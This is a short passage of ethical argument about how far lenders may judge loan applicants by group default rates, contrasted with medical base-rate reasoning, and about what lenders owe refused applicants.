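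Responsibility is hardest to divide in lending, because the lender is predicting what a person will do. Suppose 30% of applicants with a certain profile default, and a bank refuses them all. The default rate is accurate, but 70% of those refused would have repaid. The refusal judges applicants by other people's conduct, whereas assuming that a patient has a common disease implies nothing about the patient's character. If an applicant's bank statements show years of steady repayment, the bank clearly wrongs them by giving the group's rate more weight. A bank that has only the group's rate may be entitled to refuse a loan it can't afford to lose, but it should tell the applicant what evidence would change the decision.
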